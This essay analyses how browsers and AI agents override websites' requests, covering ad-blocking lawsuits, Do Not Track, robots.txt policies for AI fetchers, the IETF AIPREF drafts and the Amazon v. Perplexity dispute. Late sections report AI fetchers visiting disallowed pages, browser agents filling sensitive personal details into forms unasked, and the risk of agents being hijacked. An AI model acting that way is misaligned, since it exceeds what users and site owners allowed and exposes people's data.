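The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected that American law can punish people for breaking copy protection even when their purpose is lawful, such as testing the software for security flaws or adapting a film for disabled viewers. It wanted W3C's members to promise not to sue such people. W3C published the standard in September 2017 without that promise, and the EFF resigned from the organisation. Critics also disliked the power the standard gave makers of decryption modules. A new browser can implement every web standard correctly and still be unable to play films from the big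 streaming services, because its developer needs permission from one of these makers to include a module.

Defenders of copy protection in browsers can point out that the exception is small. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a blog post by a former Mozilla employee who strongly favours user control, calls it "a very narrow cut-out" for video. Browsers have not extended it to articles or ordinary web pages. This answers the fear that publishers would copy-protect the rest of the web, but it doesn't help a researcher who wants to examine the copy-protection module.

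### Pop-up windows

Around 2000, many sites opened advertisements in new windows that covered the page or appeared when the visitor tried to leave. Several browsers began blocking these pop-ups, and Microsoft added a blocker to Internet Explorer in 2004. A script that opens a window is an instruction rather than a declared preference, but in both cases the conflict arises because the browser overrides what the site's developers chose to display.

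Banks and shops also used new windows for statements and payments, so browsers needed a way to tell wanted windows from unwanted ones. They mostly check whether the user has just clicked or pressed a key. If so, the browser treats the window as requested. If a script opens one by itself, the browser blocks it, usually shows a notice and offers to allow pop-ups from that site.

When browsers began blocking pop-ups, advertisers lost a format that people hated, and some legitimate sites had to change their code. The HTML Standard now allows browsers to block pop-ups. The page's script can detect that no window opened, so the site can ask the visitor to click a link instead.

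### Ad blocking and Axel Springer's lawsuits

Blocking advertisements within a page threatens a publisher's income much more directly. Adblock Plus, a browser extension made by the German company Eyeo, uses a "blacklist" of the addresses and file features of known advertisements. It stops the browser from fetching some advertisements and hides others after they load.

Eyeo also keeps a "whitelist" of advertisements the extension lets through. According to FSFE (2025), a European free-software organisation, advertisers get their advertisements onto it by meeting Eyeo's standards for acceptable advertising, disclosing their annual turnover and paying a fee. Users can block these advertisements too, but the Bundesgerichtshof (2019), Germany's highest civil court, noted that more than 90% of users keep the default settings.

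Axel Springer, the publisher of *Bild* and *Die Welt*, sued Eyeo in 2014 for unfair competition. An appeal court in Cologne partly agreed, finding that Eyeo had cut advertisers off from their customers and then made them pay to regain access. Germany's Federal Court of Justice overturned that ruling in April 2018, according to IPKat's *German FCJ declares AdBlock Plus legal* (2018). The court reasoned that users decide for themselves whether to install an ad blocker, so Eyeo interferes with the publisher only indirectly.

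The user's decision is a good justification for the blocking, since people install Adblock Plus deliberately, but a weaker one for the whitelist. If nine in ten users never change the settings, Eyeo largely decides which advertisements they see, and it earns money from the exceptions. Henrich (2020) reported in *Ad blocker could contravene German cartel law* that the Bundesgerichtshof confirmed in October 2019 that the ad blocker was lawful under competition law, but sent a case back to Munich because the judges there had left questions of cartel law unanswered.

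Springer meanwhile argued under copyright law that a website is a computer program and that an ad blocker alters it without permission. To display a page, a browser reads the site's HTML, builds a temporary model of the page in the computer's memory, and draws the page from that model. Adblock Plus changes the model but leaves the site's files alone. Springer claimed that the model is still an expression of its program.

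Two courts in Hamburg rejected this, in January 2022 and August 2023. The appeal court held that Adblock Plus affected only how the program ran, not its substance. But on 31 July 2025 the Bundesgerichtshof's *Werbeblocker IV* (2025) set aside the main part of that decision. The Hamburg judges had written that the ad blocker overwrote some of Springer's commands and directly changed code, which was hard to reconcile with their conclusion. They had also not addressed Springer's argument that browsers run on bytecode, an intermediate form of code that copyright might protect.

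This latest ruling does not make ad blocking illegal. It sends the case back to Hamburg with a list of questions:

- Does Springer's site contain or generate code that copyright protects? The EU's Court of Justice held in October 2024, in a case about software for cheating at Sony's video games, that the law protects a program's literal code and not what the program does.
- If so, does the ad blocker alter that code? Springer says that the cheating software changed only values that the game had stored in memory, whereas Adblock Plus changes the code itself.
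- Does Springer hold the rights to the code, and did it consent to such changes by putting its pages online for anyone to read?
- If it did not consent, does the law allow the changes anyway, for example as part of using the program for its intended purpose?
- Is Eyeo responsible for any infringement?

In *German court decision*, eyeo attributed the setback to unclear reasoning by the Hamburg court and suggested that the court only needed to explain itself better. That plays down the setback, because the federal judges said they could not rule out an infringement.

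Eyeo's argument is stronger on what a victory for Springer might lead to. By its account, the first Hamburg court warned that, under Springer's argument, people would need a site's consent to block pop-ups or switch off JavaScript, the language of most web scripts. Eyeo's earlier statement, *Landgericht Hamburg weist Klage der Axel Springer SE ab* (2022), added translation tools and aids for blind people to the list. Forced colours, for instance, change the styles in the browser's temporary model of the page much as an ad blocker does when it hides a banner. A court could still distinguish the two by asking whether the change was necessary for using the page. IPKat's *To block or not to block, that is the question* (2025) expects the Hamburg courts to consider this defence, among others, if they find an infringement.

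Springer also complains that in 2016 a faulty entry in the blacklist hid parts of the journalism on one of its sites. Readers would have had trouble noticing, just as someone using VoiceOver can't tell that Safari has left out a list. The Hamburg appeal court thought the error made no difference to the copyright question, but such errors are a real risk of relying on someone else's list to identify advertisements.

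### Browsers that call themselves Chrome

Every time a browser requests a page, it sends a line of text that is supposed to identify it. Chrome's begins with "Mozilla/5.0" and ends with "Chrome/149.0.0.0 Safari/537.36", so it names two rival products as well as Chrome. Makers of new browsers kept adding the names of older ones because many sites search this line for a familiar name and switch off features, or turn the visitor away, if they don't find it.

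Some go further. According to Educated Guesswork, Vivaldi mostly sends Chrome's line unchanged, and Brave does something similar much of the time. Both are built on Chromium, so a page that works in Chrome should normally work in them. (Perplexity's AI browser, Comet, also identifies itself as Chrome, and Amazon has sued the company over it.)

Developers have legitimate reasons to want to know which browser a visitor uses. They may need to work around a fault in one browser, or may not want to support software they have never tested. A disguised browser makes both harder. But developers who block Vivaldi by name are usually guessing that something won't work. They are often wrong, and visitors then can't use a page that their browser could have displayed properly.

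The HTTP standard discourages browsers from using one another's names to claim compatibility, because this defeats the purpose of the User-Agent line. But if a browser does identify itself as another, the standard lets sites assume that its user wants pages made for that other browser, even if those pages work less well in the real one. Browser makers and most sites have tolerated the practice for decades.

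W3C's duty of honesty doesn't forbid a browser from identifying itself as another browser, since a user agent owes that duty to the user, not the site. The disguise also has a drawback for browsers that use it. A site that counts visitors by browser name will undercount Vivaldi users, which gives the site's developers less reason to test their pages in Vivaldi.

### Do Not Track

Do Not Track was a browser setting that let users ask sites and advertising networks not to track them across the web. When it was on, the browser added the line `DNT: 1` to its requests. Mozilla was the first browser maker to offer it, in Firefox 4. The signal did not block any tracking, so it worked only if the companies receiving it chose to comply.

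According to The Independent's *Microsoft turns off 'Do Not Track' as default Internet Explorer setting*, advertisers had agreed to honour the Do Not Track signal as long as browsers did not switch it on by default. In May 2012 Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would switch it on by default. It later softened this plan slightly. MediaPost's *Can Apache's Do-Not-Track Killer Survive?* (2012) reported that people installing Windows 8 would choose between "express settings", which included Do Not Track, and customised ones.

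Members of the W3C group drafting the standard disagreed about whether clicking "express settings" counted as informed consent. Their draft required the signal to reflect the user's preference, not that of an institution or network. But The Register's *Apache man disables Internet Explorer 10 privacy setting* (2012) noted that the group had added that passage after Microsoft released a preview of Windows 8.

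Roy Fielding, one of the draft's authors, was also a leading developer of Apache, the software that ran about 60% of websites. He changed Apache's standard configuration so that servers deleted the signal whenever it came from Internet Explorer 10. Steffen (2012), in *Apache 2.4.3 overrides IE10 do-not-track setting*, reproduced the new lines:

```
BrowserMatch "MSIE 10.0;" bad_DNT
RequestHeader unset DNT env=bad_DNT
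```

The first line marks any request from Internet Explorer 10, and the second removes the signal from marked requests. The site's own software then receives these requests as if the visitor had expressed no preference.

Fielding argued that Do Not Track could protect people only if advertisers believed that a person had chosen it. If Microsoft sent the signal for everyone, advertisers would ignore it, and users who cared about tracking would have no way to say so. He was right about how the signal worked, but his remedy, which was to have Apache delete the signal when it came from Internet Explorer 10, did the same harm. Because a default "1" looks the same as a chosen "1", Apache also deleted the signal of users who had deliberately switched it on.

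Critics noted that Fielding worked for Adobe, which sold software for online advertising. MediaPost added that the change took the decision away from site owners, and that those whose privacy policies promised to honour the signal might have to reverse the change. Site owners who knew about the lines could undo the change by deleting them.

The Register overstated the immediate effect when it reported that millions of servers would ignore the setting. A participant in Steffen's discussion explained that upgrading Apache did not normally replace a site's existing configuration, so the change mostly affected new installations. The privacy researcher Jonathan Mayer reported the change as a bug and bet that it would not last. Apache's developers disabled the lines in the next release.

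Advertisers still had an excuse to ignore Do Not Track, and few of them honoured it. In April 2015 Microsoft (2015) announced that it would stop turning the signal on in the express settings. Brendon Lynch, its chief privacy officer, said sites could otherwise argue that the signal didn't reflect the user's preference, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Stops Turning On Do-Not-Track Commands* (2015).

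W3C ended work on the Do Not Track standard in January 2019 because too few companies had adopted it. Apple removed the setting from Safari the same year, partly because sites could use it to help recognise visitors, and Mozilla removed it from Firefox in 2025. Internet Explorer 10 had turned the signal on by default, but that can't fully explain the standard's failure, since advertisers still didn't support it after Microsoft dropped the default. Honouring the signal would have cost advertisers money, and in most places companies faced no penalty for ignoring it.

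### Global Privacy Control

A group of browser makers, publishers and privacy organisations launched a successor, Global Privacy Control, in 2020. It is technically almost identical, a line reading `Sec-GPC: 1`, but it carries a narrower request, that the site not sell or share the person's data. It differs mainly in its legal force, because California, Colorado and several other American states require many businesses to treat such a signal as a valid request to opt out. In August 2022 California's attorney general announced a $1.2 million settlement with the cosmetics chain Sephora, which had, among other things, failed to act on the signal.

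Colorado's rules also settle the argument over Internet Explorer 10. A signal doesn't count if it is switched on by default in a browser that came with the device. It does count if the person installed a tool advertised as protecting their privacy, even if the tool sends the signal without asking again, because installing the tool is treated as the person's choice. A California law signed in October 2025 requires browser makers to offer the setting from January 2027. In states without laws requiring companies to honor the signal, a company can still ignore it, as it could ignore Do Not Track.

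### What separates accepted from disputed overrides

Four questions help explain why some of these overrides became routine while others led to lawsuits: whose interest the override serves, whether the user chose it, who is worse off because of it, and whether the user can see and reverse it. The table applies them to the cases above and to two earlier ones.

| Override | Who benefits | Did the user choose it? | Who bears the cost | Can the user see and reverse it? | Outcome |
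|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking pop-ups | User | No, it is a default | Advertisers, some honest sites | Yes | Accepted |
| Saving passwords despite "off" | User, browser maker | Partly, by answering a prompt | Banks, users of shared computers | Yes | Accepted, after years of resistance |
| Blocking advertisements | User, Eyeo | Yes, but not the exceptions | Publishers | Mostly, but not wrongly hidden articles | Still in court |
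| Sending Chrome's name | User, browser maker | No | Sites, slightly | Hardly | Tolerated |
| Leaving out lists without bullets | Screen reader users, in Apple's view | No | Screen reader users, if Apple is wrong | No | Disputed by developers |
| Deleting Do Not Track | Advertisers | No | User | No | Withdrawn |

A better test of an override than whose interest it serves is whether users would agree to it if someone explained it to them. Nearly everyone claims to be helping the user, as the banks and Fielding did. Hardly anyone would object to HSTS once they understood that without it they might send their password to a thief, but many people who had switched on Do Not Track would have objected to Fielding's change.

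Browsers can override sites by default with almost no objection, as they do when they block pop-ups. Microsoft's Do Not Track default caused trouble because, unlike pop-up blocking, it depended on advertisers' cooperation, and they could refuse by pointing out that no user had made the request. The user's choice also matters when a court decides who is responsible. The German ruling of 2018 relied on people having installed Adblock Plus themselves, so it would be less help to a company that added an ad blocker to a browser people already had.

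The harm an override does to others best predicts whether it will be disputed, but it is a poor guide to who is right. A decade of lawsuits was worthwhile for Springer because it was losing advertising revenue. Nobody has sued Apple over missing lists, and the people affected may not know they have lost anything. An override can therefore be accepted because it is harmless, or because the people it harms are few, poorly organised or unaware of it.

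Whether users can see and reverse an override seems to have had little influence on whether it became accepted. Few Vivaldi users, for example, know what name their browser sends. But mistakes are corrected much sooner when users can see and reverse them. A customer whose browser blocks a payment window sees the notice and allows the window within seconds, while a reader had no reason to look for the part of an article that Adblock Plus hid.

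## What sites ask of AI systems and what AI agents do

With Do Not Track, users asked companies not to track them, and most companies ignored the request. Publishers are in a similar position with AI companies. They can ask a company not to use their pages to train its models or in its answers, but they mostly depend on its goodwill. Several large AI companies have agreed on a common way for sites to refuse training, which happens without a user's request. They disagree about how to treat pages that their software reads to answer a user's question.

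### robots.txt and pages fetched for a user

Site owners have used robots.txt for about three decades to ask automated visitors to stay away. It became a formal internet standard, RFC 9309, in 2022, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic clarifies what its three web crawlers do*. A recipe site might publish these lines:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: ChatGPT-User
Disallow: /recipes/
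```

GPTBot and ChatGPT-User are names OpenAI's software uses when it requests a page. In the lines, the site asks GPTBot to stay out entirely and ChatGPT-User to stay out of the recipes.

RFC 9309 is about crawlers, programs that move through the web automatically and collect pages. Browsers have never checked robots.txt before opening a link. An AI company can therefore argue that its software is acting as a browser when it fetches a page for a user, and that the file doesn't apply.

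OpenAI tells site owners to use robots.txt to control GPTBot, which collects training material, and OAI-SearchBot, which finds pages for ChatGPT's search results. It treats ChatGPT-User, which visits pages when someone asks ChatGPT a question, differently. Because a user starts these visits, OpenAI says, "robots.txt rules may not apply". PPC Land reported in *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* that OpenAI had removed earlier wording under which ChatGPT-User would comply, and took this to mean that ChatGPT-User will ignore the file. The new wording is less definite than that, and site owners can't tell from it when the rules do apply.

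Anthropic applies robots.txt to all three of its bots, including Claude-User, which fetches pages in response to users' questions. It also says its bots won't try to get past CAPTCHAs, the puzzles sites use to keep programs out. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot* reports that Perplexity says its equivalent, Perplexity-User, generally ignores robots.txt. Google said the same in its 2025 developer documentation about what it calls user-triggered fetchers.

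| Company | What fetches pages for a user | Does it follow robots.txt? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT-User | The rules "may not apply" |
| Anthropic | Claude-User | Yes |
| Perplexity | Perplexity-User | Generally not |
| Google | User-triggered fetchers | Generally not, as of 2025 |

The comparison with a browser is convincing when someone pastes a link into ChatGPT and asks for a summary, because they have chosen the page as clearly as if they had clicked on it. But someone who asks how long to roast a leg of lamb has not chosen any page, and may never learn which ones ChatGPT opened. OpenAI's policy covers both cases with the same phrase. By the test used earlier for browsers, ChatGPT would be following the user if it ignored a recipe site's request in order to summarize the pasted link, but it would be overriding the site if it did so to answer the cooking question.

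The drawback of Anthropic's policy, by contrast, is that if the recipe site disallows Claude-User, a person who can open the recipe in a browser can't get Claude to fetch it, even with the link. The policy also doesn't cover everything Claude does on the web. Anthropic has a separate page about Claude-Agent, the name used by the browsers it hosts for Claude to complete tasks in.

### How often AI fetchers visit disallowed pages

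TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI companies for access, counted AI visits to pages that sites had disallowed in the first half of 2026. On the European sites it discussed, about 15% of the AI page-fetchers it identified reached such pages, according to Search Engine Journal. ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and Youbot each did so on nearly half of the European sites that had named them in robots.txt.

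TollBit counts any request for a disallowed page as a bypass, whatever the company's policy. The figure for ChatGPT-User is therefore what one would expect from OpenAI's documentation. It also doesn't show that ChatGPT-User complied on the other sites, because users may never have asked a question that led there. TollBit can only count software it can recognize. An AI browser that identifies itself as Chrome would look like a human visitor, so one can learn little from these figures about agents that work inside a user's own browser.

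The same data suggest that following robots.txt can put an AI company at a disadvantage. In North America, 26% of sites disallow Claude-User and 26% disallow Perplexity-User, compared with 9% and 13% in Europe. Claude's users lose access to at least part of those sites, while Perplexity's users mostly don't.

Some sites are turning to access controls instead. Cloudflare, which delivers pages and filters traffic for many websites, planned to change its default settings for new customers from 15 September 2026. On pages with advertisements, it would block the training crawlers and agents it recognised but let search crawlers through. As with Microsoft's Do Not Track default, the request to keep out would come from a default rather than each site owner's decision. But Cloudflare can block the software it recognises without the AI companies' cooperation.

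### From naming crawlers to naming uses

A site that wants to refuse all AI training through robots.txt has to list every training crawler by name and add new ones as they appear. The IETF set up the AIPREF working group in January 2025 to let sites state instead how others may use their material. The group has since agreed to treat these preferences separately from access, so robots.txt covers whether software may fetch a page, and an AIPREF statement covers how the copy may be used.

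The group expected to finish by September 2025. IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) reports that several participants raised such basic objections to the draft that the group had to rethink its approach.

In a review, one critic, Eric Rescorla, described an imaginary AI company that collects as many pages as companies do today but trains its model on only a few (quoted in Nottingham's reply in *WG Last Call*, 2025). It stores the rest and looks them up when someone asks a question. A publisher would see no difference, because the company still uses the publisher's pages to write answers, but a preference against training would no longer cover most of those pages.

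Rescorla wanted categories based on what the material is used for. He suggested that most publishers accept software that helps people find their pages but object to software that produces a substitute for them. A summary with a link falls between the two. The IETF's account made a similar point by comparing a preference about AI to a preference about whether programmers may use Python.

The categories have changed several times since:

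| Version | Categories |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | Automated processing, AI training, generative AI training, search |
| October 2025 | Foundation model production, AI output, search |
| 19 August 2026 | AI model training, search |
| September 2026 | AI training, AI use, search |

The current version is by Paul Keller, of the think tank Open Future, and Martin Thomson, of Mozilla. Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, define the three categories as follows:

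- **AI training** means using material to change the learned parameters of a generative model, which are the numbers that determine what it produces. It doesn't cover a model used only for other tasks, such as filtering spam.
- **AI use** means giving material to a generative model as input, unless the user provided it directly.
- **Search** means using material to select pages and direct people to them. The results must link to the original, and any excerpts must help people judge whether a page is relevant. Summaries don't count as search, but translating an excerpt or reading it aloud does.

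"AI use" covers most of what an AI agent does when it reads a page. The IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) record publishers pressing for a category like this. The publishers cited data showing that visits from software gathering material for AI answers were replacing visits from search engines, and they worried about garbled answers such as "Frankenstein recipes". Another participant objected that controlling what people do with information after publication goes against the basic bargain of the open web.

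The new category brings back part of the problem Rescorla identified, because the category depends on whether a generative model reads the page. Software that assembled the same answer by older methods would fall outside it. But the category is easier to apply than a test of whether an answer substitutes for the page, which would depend on the question and on how much the reader needed to know.

### Combining conflicting statements

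A site can allow or disallow each category of use, or not mention it. The software that receives the page ends up with a value of "allowed", "disallowed" or "unknown" for each category.

A site may make more than one statement about the same page. IETF (2025) slides showed statements in the robots.txt file and in a line that the server sends with a page. Suppose a recipe site's robots.txt contains the general statement `train-ai=y, search=y`, but the server sends `train-ai=n` with a recipe by a guest writer. Under Keller and Thomson's rule, a use is disallowed if any statement disallows it. Otherwise, it is allowed if any statement allows it, and unknown if none mentions it.

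| Category | Statement for the whole site | Statement for the recipe | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI training | Allowed | Disallowed | Disallowed |
| AI use | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Unknown |
| Search | Allowed | Not mentioned | Allowed |

A chatbot company that follows these preferences would leave the recipe out of its training data. A search company could still train a model on the recipe if it used the model only to run its search engine, because the search category takes precedence over the other two. If the site had also sold the chatbot company a licence to train on the recipe, the licence would probably override the preferences.

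The result for AI use is the least helpful. Rescorla asked how "unknown" differs from "allowed", since a company must eventually use a page or not. The difference matters only if the company, or the law where it operates, distinguishes silence from permission. Keller and Thomson mention that software could assign a default value but don't recommend one.

Small errors can also invalidate a preference. A site that writes `search="n"`, with quotation marks, has expressed no preference about search. A capital letter in the name of a category makes every preference in that statement unknown. Software can then do the opposite of what the site wanted without overriding anything, as a browser can when it doesn't recognise `autocomplete="none"`.

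The order of values within a statement can matter too. If a site writes `train-ai=n, train-ai=y` in a single statement, only the last value counts, so training is allowed. If it puts the same two values in separate statements, training is disallowed.

### When the user supplies the page

The AI use category exempts material that the user has "directly provided." The October 2025 category "AI output" already left out material that someone gave to the system directly, according to Open Future (2026). The group has not decided whether giving the system a web address counts as directly providing the material.

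| What the user does | Does the site's preference about AI use apply? |
|---|---|
| Uploads a copy of the recipe | No |
| Pastes the recipe's web address | Undecided |
| Asks how to roast lamb, and the system finds the recipe | Yes |
| Tells an agent to buy the ingredients, and it reads several shops' pages | Yes, on the current wording |

This exemption is narrower than OpenAI's for robots.txt. When ChatGPT finds the recipe by itself, OpenAI treats the visit as initiated by the user, but the user hasn't directly provided the recipe. A company could therefore follow its own robots.txt policy when it fetches the page and still go against the site's preference when its model reads the page.

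At the April meeting, one participant worried that people would get around sites' controls by pasting addresses into AI systems. This could well happen, but those people would at least have chosen the page themselves. If an address doesn't count as direct provision, a site could ask an AI system not to read a page to someone who could open it in any browser. If it does, AI companies might be tempted to treat links their own software found as links the user supplied.

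EDRLab, a digital publishing organisation, distinguishes cases by whether the user knows what the system is using. Someone who gives a document to a translation program is arguably in control and takes responsibility for it. That doesn't apply when a system fetches news articles without telling the user. But EDRLab also points out that Adobe's image generator, Firefly, checks the preferences attached to files, even files the user supplies. Adobe sells Firefly to professionals as commercially safe, so its customers have their own reasons to want the check.

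The disagreement continued through the autumn. On 31 August, Nate Hake started a discussion on the IETF group's mailing list about three scenarios for what a user has "directly provided", and five other people replied within three days. On 21 October, Hake asked why the group was "protecting non-consensual AI 'user' usage". In early November, the group's co-chair, Mark Nottingham, was still collecting issues that needed proposals or discussion before its next meeting.

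### Reasons for ignoring a preference

The AIPREF working group has always expected that software would sometimes have good reason not to do what a site asked, but its members have disagreed about whether to specify the reasons.

The IETF's *AI Preference Vocabulary* (2025), a working version from August 2025, gave examples of who might ignore a site's preference: people who needed captions or accessible formats, a library cataloguing old web pages, or a website checking uploads for harmful content. Under *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2025), the draft that the IETF group hoped to approve that September, recipients "MAY choose to respect" preferences and could ignore them where "widely recognized priorities" justified it. The draft listed free expression, safety, education, scholarship, research, preservation, interoperability and accessibility as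 examples of these priorities.

Rescorla asked the group to delete the passage. He argued that if nobody has to follow a preference, nobody needs a reason for not following it. He also expected readers to conclude that reasons missing from the list were less valid, even though the draft said the list was incomplete.

The group returned to the question in April 2026 and considered three approaches. Some participants wanted to keep a list of examples because cautious institutions, such as libraries and universities, might otherwise give up uses they were entitled to. Others preferred a minimal text.

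The third approach came from Timid Robot Zehta, of Creative Commons, an organisation that publishes free copyright licences. Zehta (2026), in *AIPREF Vocabulary Exclusions*, proposed four uses that would be exempt whatever a site preferred:

- Anyone could use material to detect malicious content.
- Any end user could use it for translation and for accessibility tools.
- Archives could use it if they kept the site's preferences attached.
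- Cultural heritage institutions and non-profit research or educational organisations could use it for analysis and research.

Zehta's text would have given disabled users much firmer protection than a list of examples. But one participant strongly opposed exemptions, arguing that they resembled licence terms, which the group had no authority to write. The text would also have raised the problem that PDF 2.0 left open when it gave assistive software access to every document. The same AI agent may read pages aloud to a blind person and summarise them for other users, and a site can't tell which it is doing.

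The minimal approach has prevailed for now. In the draft of 19 August 2026, Keller and Thomson (2026) wrote that whoever receives a preference "has a choice whether to follow" it. They left the circumstances that might justify either decision outside the specification. The September draft has the same wording, and both drafts carry a notice that the working group has not reached consensus on the text.

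The AIPREF draft is therefore less strict with software than the "should not" attached to `autocomplete="off"`. It doesn't require a company to have a valid reason for disregarding an AIPREF statement.

Rescorla's argument is sound if the preferences stay voluntary, but other rules may make them binding. According to *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026), companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to following machine-readable preferences. Most of the largest American and European AI companies have signed. Keller and Thomson intend their vocabulary for use both where preferences create legal obligations and where they don't, and they state that it doesn't affect existing exceptions to copyright. A library with good lawyers can rely on that statement, but a small charity that makes accessible books might have found an explicit mention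 of accessibility more reassuring.

The September draft mentions accessibility only under search, where it allows software to translate an excerpt or read it aloud. If a blind person's software uses a generative model to describe the photographs on a page that has disallowed AI use, the description goes against the site's preference unless the photographs count as something the user directly provided. The software's maker is free to override the preference, but the draft doesn't single this out as a good reason to do so.

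Badii (2025), in *AI Preferences Signaling*, urged the group to consider how preferences would affect people other than publishers, including their access to information. A new discussion of "use cases for accessibility" began on the mailing list on 3 November 2026.

The EFF objects to the project more broadly. In *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF*, Noble (2026) defends automated access to public information because people depend on it to find, preserve and analyse what is online. AIPREF's current drafts don't restrict access or require anyone to follow a preference about use. The EFF's concern is stronger where something like the EU's code turns those preferences into commitments.

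### A shared signal against training

In late October 2026, while the working group argued about AI use, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they would support a proposal by Kevin Kelley of Anthropic for signalling preferences about training. A `User-agent` line in robots.txt normally names a crawler. *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* describes a scheme in which the line can name a purpose instead. A site could then refuse training by all participating companies with a few lines, which many existing crawlers could read without having to support a new format.

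The proposal has no formal standing at the IETF, where anyone can submit a draft. Cooper thinks this may not matter if the largest companies support it, as all four have promised to by 2027. She finds it striking that the proposal has no equivalent for search, although Google and Microsoft run almost the entire web search market. They could have made it simple for a site to allow search but refuse training.

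The companies will also apply the signal differently:

- OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* presents the signal as an addition to its existing controls for individual crawlers.
- Anthropic follows any rule that names its training crawler, ClaudeBot, even if the site's general signal says something different.
- Google will also apply the signal to "grounding", in which its Gemini models base an answer on pages they have looked up, as Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reported.
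- Microsoft will stop treating two older tags, NoArchive and NoCache, as a way to opt out of AI on 1 March 2027. Sites that rely on them will have to switch to the new signal.

If a site owner refuses training in general but allows ClaudeBot by name, Anthropic will train on the site's pages, while AIPREF's rule for combining statements would normally favour the refusal. Anthropic's reading is reasonable, because an owner who names ClaudeBot has probably thought about it, but it might surprise one who added a permissive line years ago and forgot about it. Under Google's broader reading, an owner who objects to training but would like Gemini to cite the site can't express both wishes through the signal alone.

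A training crawler has no user, so the companies can keep this promise by giving up some training data, without refusing a customer's request. A promise about pages that a customer wants to read would be harder to keep, so none of this settles what software should do for a user.

### Agents that click, type and buy

A shop may be willing to let AI agents read its prices but not place orders. Robots.txt covers fetching pages and AIPREF covers using their content, so the shop can't express this preference with either.

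*Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, by Samuele Marro and colleagues, proposes that sites publish a file called agent-permissions.json, modelled on robots.txt, that lists which interactions they allow. A shop could let agents search its catalogue, for example, but forbid them to press the button that completes a purchase. The file could also direct agents to an interface designed for programs, if the site has one.

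Marro and colleagues argue that sites without such a file tend to block every agent, including useful ones such as accessibility tools, and that sites with one could focus on blocking agents that disobey it. But a site can catch a disobedient agent only if it recognises it as an agent, and an agent in a customer's own browser can look just like the customer.

A shop that banned purchases by agents would lose some sales, so it has a reason not to forbid everything. A site that earns its money from advertisements would lose less by turning agents away.

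WebMCP, a proposal from engineers at Google and Microsoft, lets a page offer functions that an agent can call instead of working out which boxes and buttons to use. A railway's page could offer a function that takes two stations and a date and returns a list of trains. The offer is closer to a hint than a prohibition, because the agent can still use the ordinary form.

Apple's Safari team objects to building separate functions for AI agents and argues that browser makers and sites should improve HTML and ARIA for everyone. If the railway labels its date field properly, the label helps screen readers, autofill and any AI agent that reads the accessibility tree. A blind customer who doesn't use an agent gains nothing if the railway adds a function for agents but leaves the form unchanged.

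This objection is strong for ordinary forms, where HTML can already describe most fields. It is weaker for a drawing program, say, where an agent might need dozens of steps to do what one function could do. A site can also use both approaches, though a railway with a limited budget may pay for only one.

Better descriptions would help with a known weakness of AI agents, protecting their users' privacy. In *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (2025), Alisha Ukani and colleagues tested eight popular agents using 15 measurements, including how well each agent protected its user from tracking and whether it leaked personal information to websites. They found 30 vulnerabilities, ranging from disabled browser privacy features to agents that filled sensitive personal details into forms without being asked.

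Browsers' autofill has long put data in the wrong fields, but an agent may also submit the form before the user has seen it. The study was about harm to users, so it doesn't show how often agents override a site's requests. The total of 30 also doesn't show how often an ordinary user would run into any of these problems.

Agents can also miss what a site asks for because they read pages differently from people. Some news sites send the whole article to the browser and cover it with a notice asking the reader to subscribe. A person sees the notice, but an agent that works from the page's underlying text may read the article without detecting the notice. The notice is closer to a request than to an access control, because the server has already sent the text. Any human reader would still understand the request, but an agent that never detects it hasn't decided to override it.

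## Who is acting when an AI agent visits a site

Browser makers justify most of their overrides by saying that the browser works for its user. The maker of an AI agent can say the same only if the agent is acting for the person who gave it the task. This is harder to establish than it is for a browser, because someone who asks an agent to buy batteries doesn't choose what it clicks on. The software that selects each click usually runs on computers that belong to the agent's maker.

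Amazon has been fighting Perplexity in court since November 2025. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep the AI agent in its Comet browser out of the Amazon store, but Perplexity's customers kept using the agent there. The judges had to decide whether the customers or Perplexity were visiting Amazon.

### How Comet buys something

Comet works like Chrome but has an optional AI agent called the Assistant. The appeal judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, described how it operates, and so did Eric Rescorla, the critic of the IETF's AI categories, on the blog Educated Guesswork. If a customer is logged in to Amazon and asks for a 12-pack of batteries, the purchase goes roughly like this:

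1. Comet sends the customer's request to Perplexity's servers, with a screenshot of the page in the browser.
2. An AI model on those servers works out the next step, such as typing "AA batteries" into the search box, and sends it back.
3. Comet carries out the step on the customer's computer, which contacts Amazon using the customer's login.
4. Amazon sends a new page, Comet takes another screenshot, and the process repeats until the batteries are bought.

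Everything that reaches Amazon comes from the customer's computer, never directly from Perplexity's servers. Rescorla thinks those servers may never receive the customer's password, and Perplexity has said that it stores login details only on the customer's device (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). But a screenshot of an account page can still show Perplexity an address or past orders. The visit looks to Amazon much like the customer's own shopping, partly because Comet identifies itself as Chrome.

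### The lawsuit and the injunction

Amazon warned Perplexity's chief executive both before and after Comet came out that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome in its store. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* reports that Amazon also suspended customers' accounts at first but then changed its mind. Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025).

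Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the American anti-hacking law, which makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. The law also lets a company sue if the intrusion costs it at least $5,000 in a year. Amazon argued that Perplexity was trespassing, even if it used "code rather than a lockpick" (quoted in Insurance Journal, *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool*, 2025). Amazon also complained that criminals could hijack the Assistant and that customers who used it missed the shopping experience Amazon had designed.

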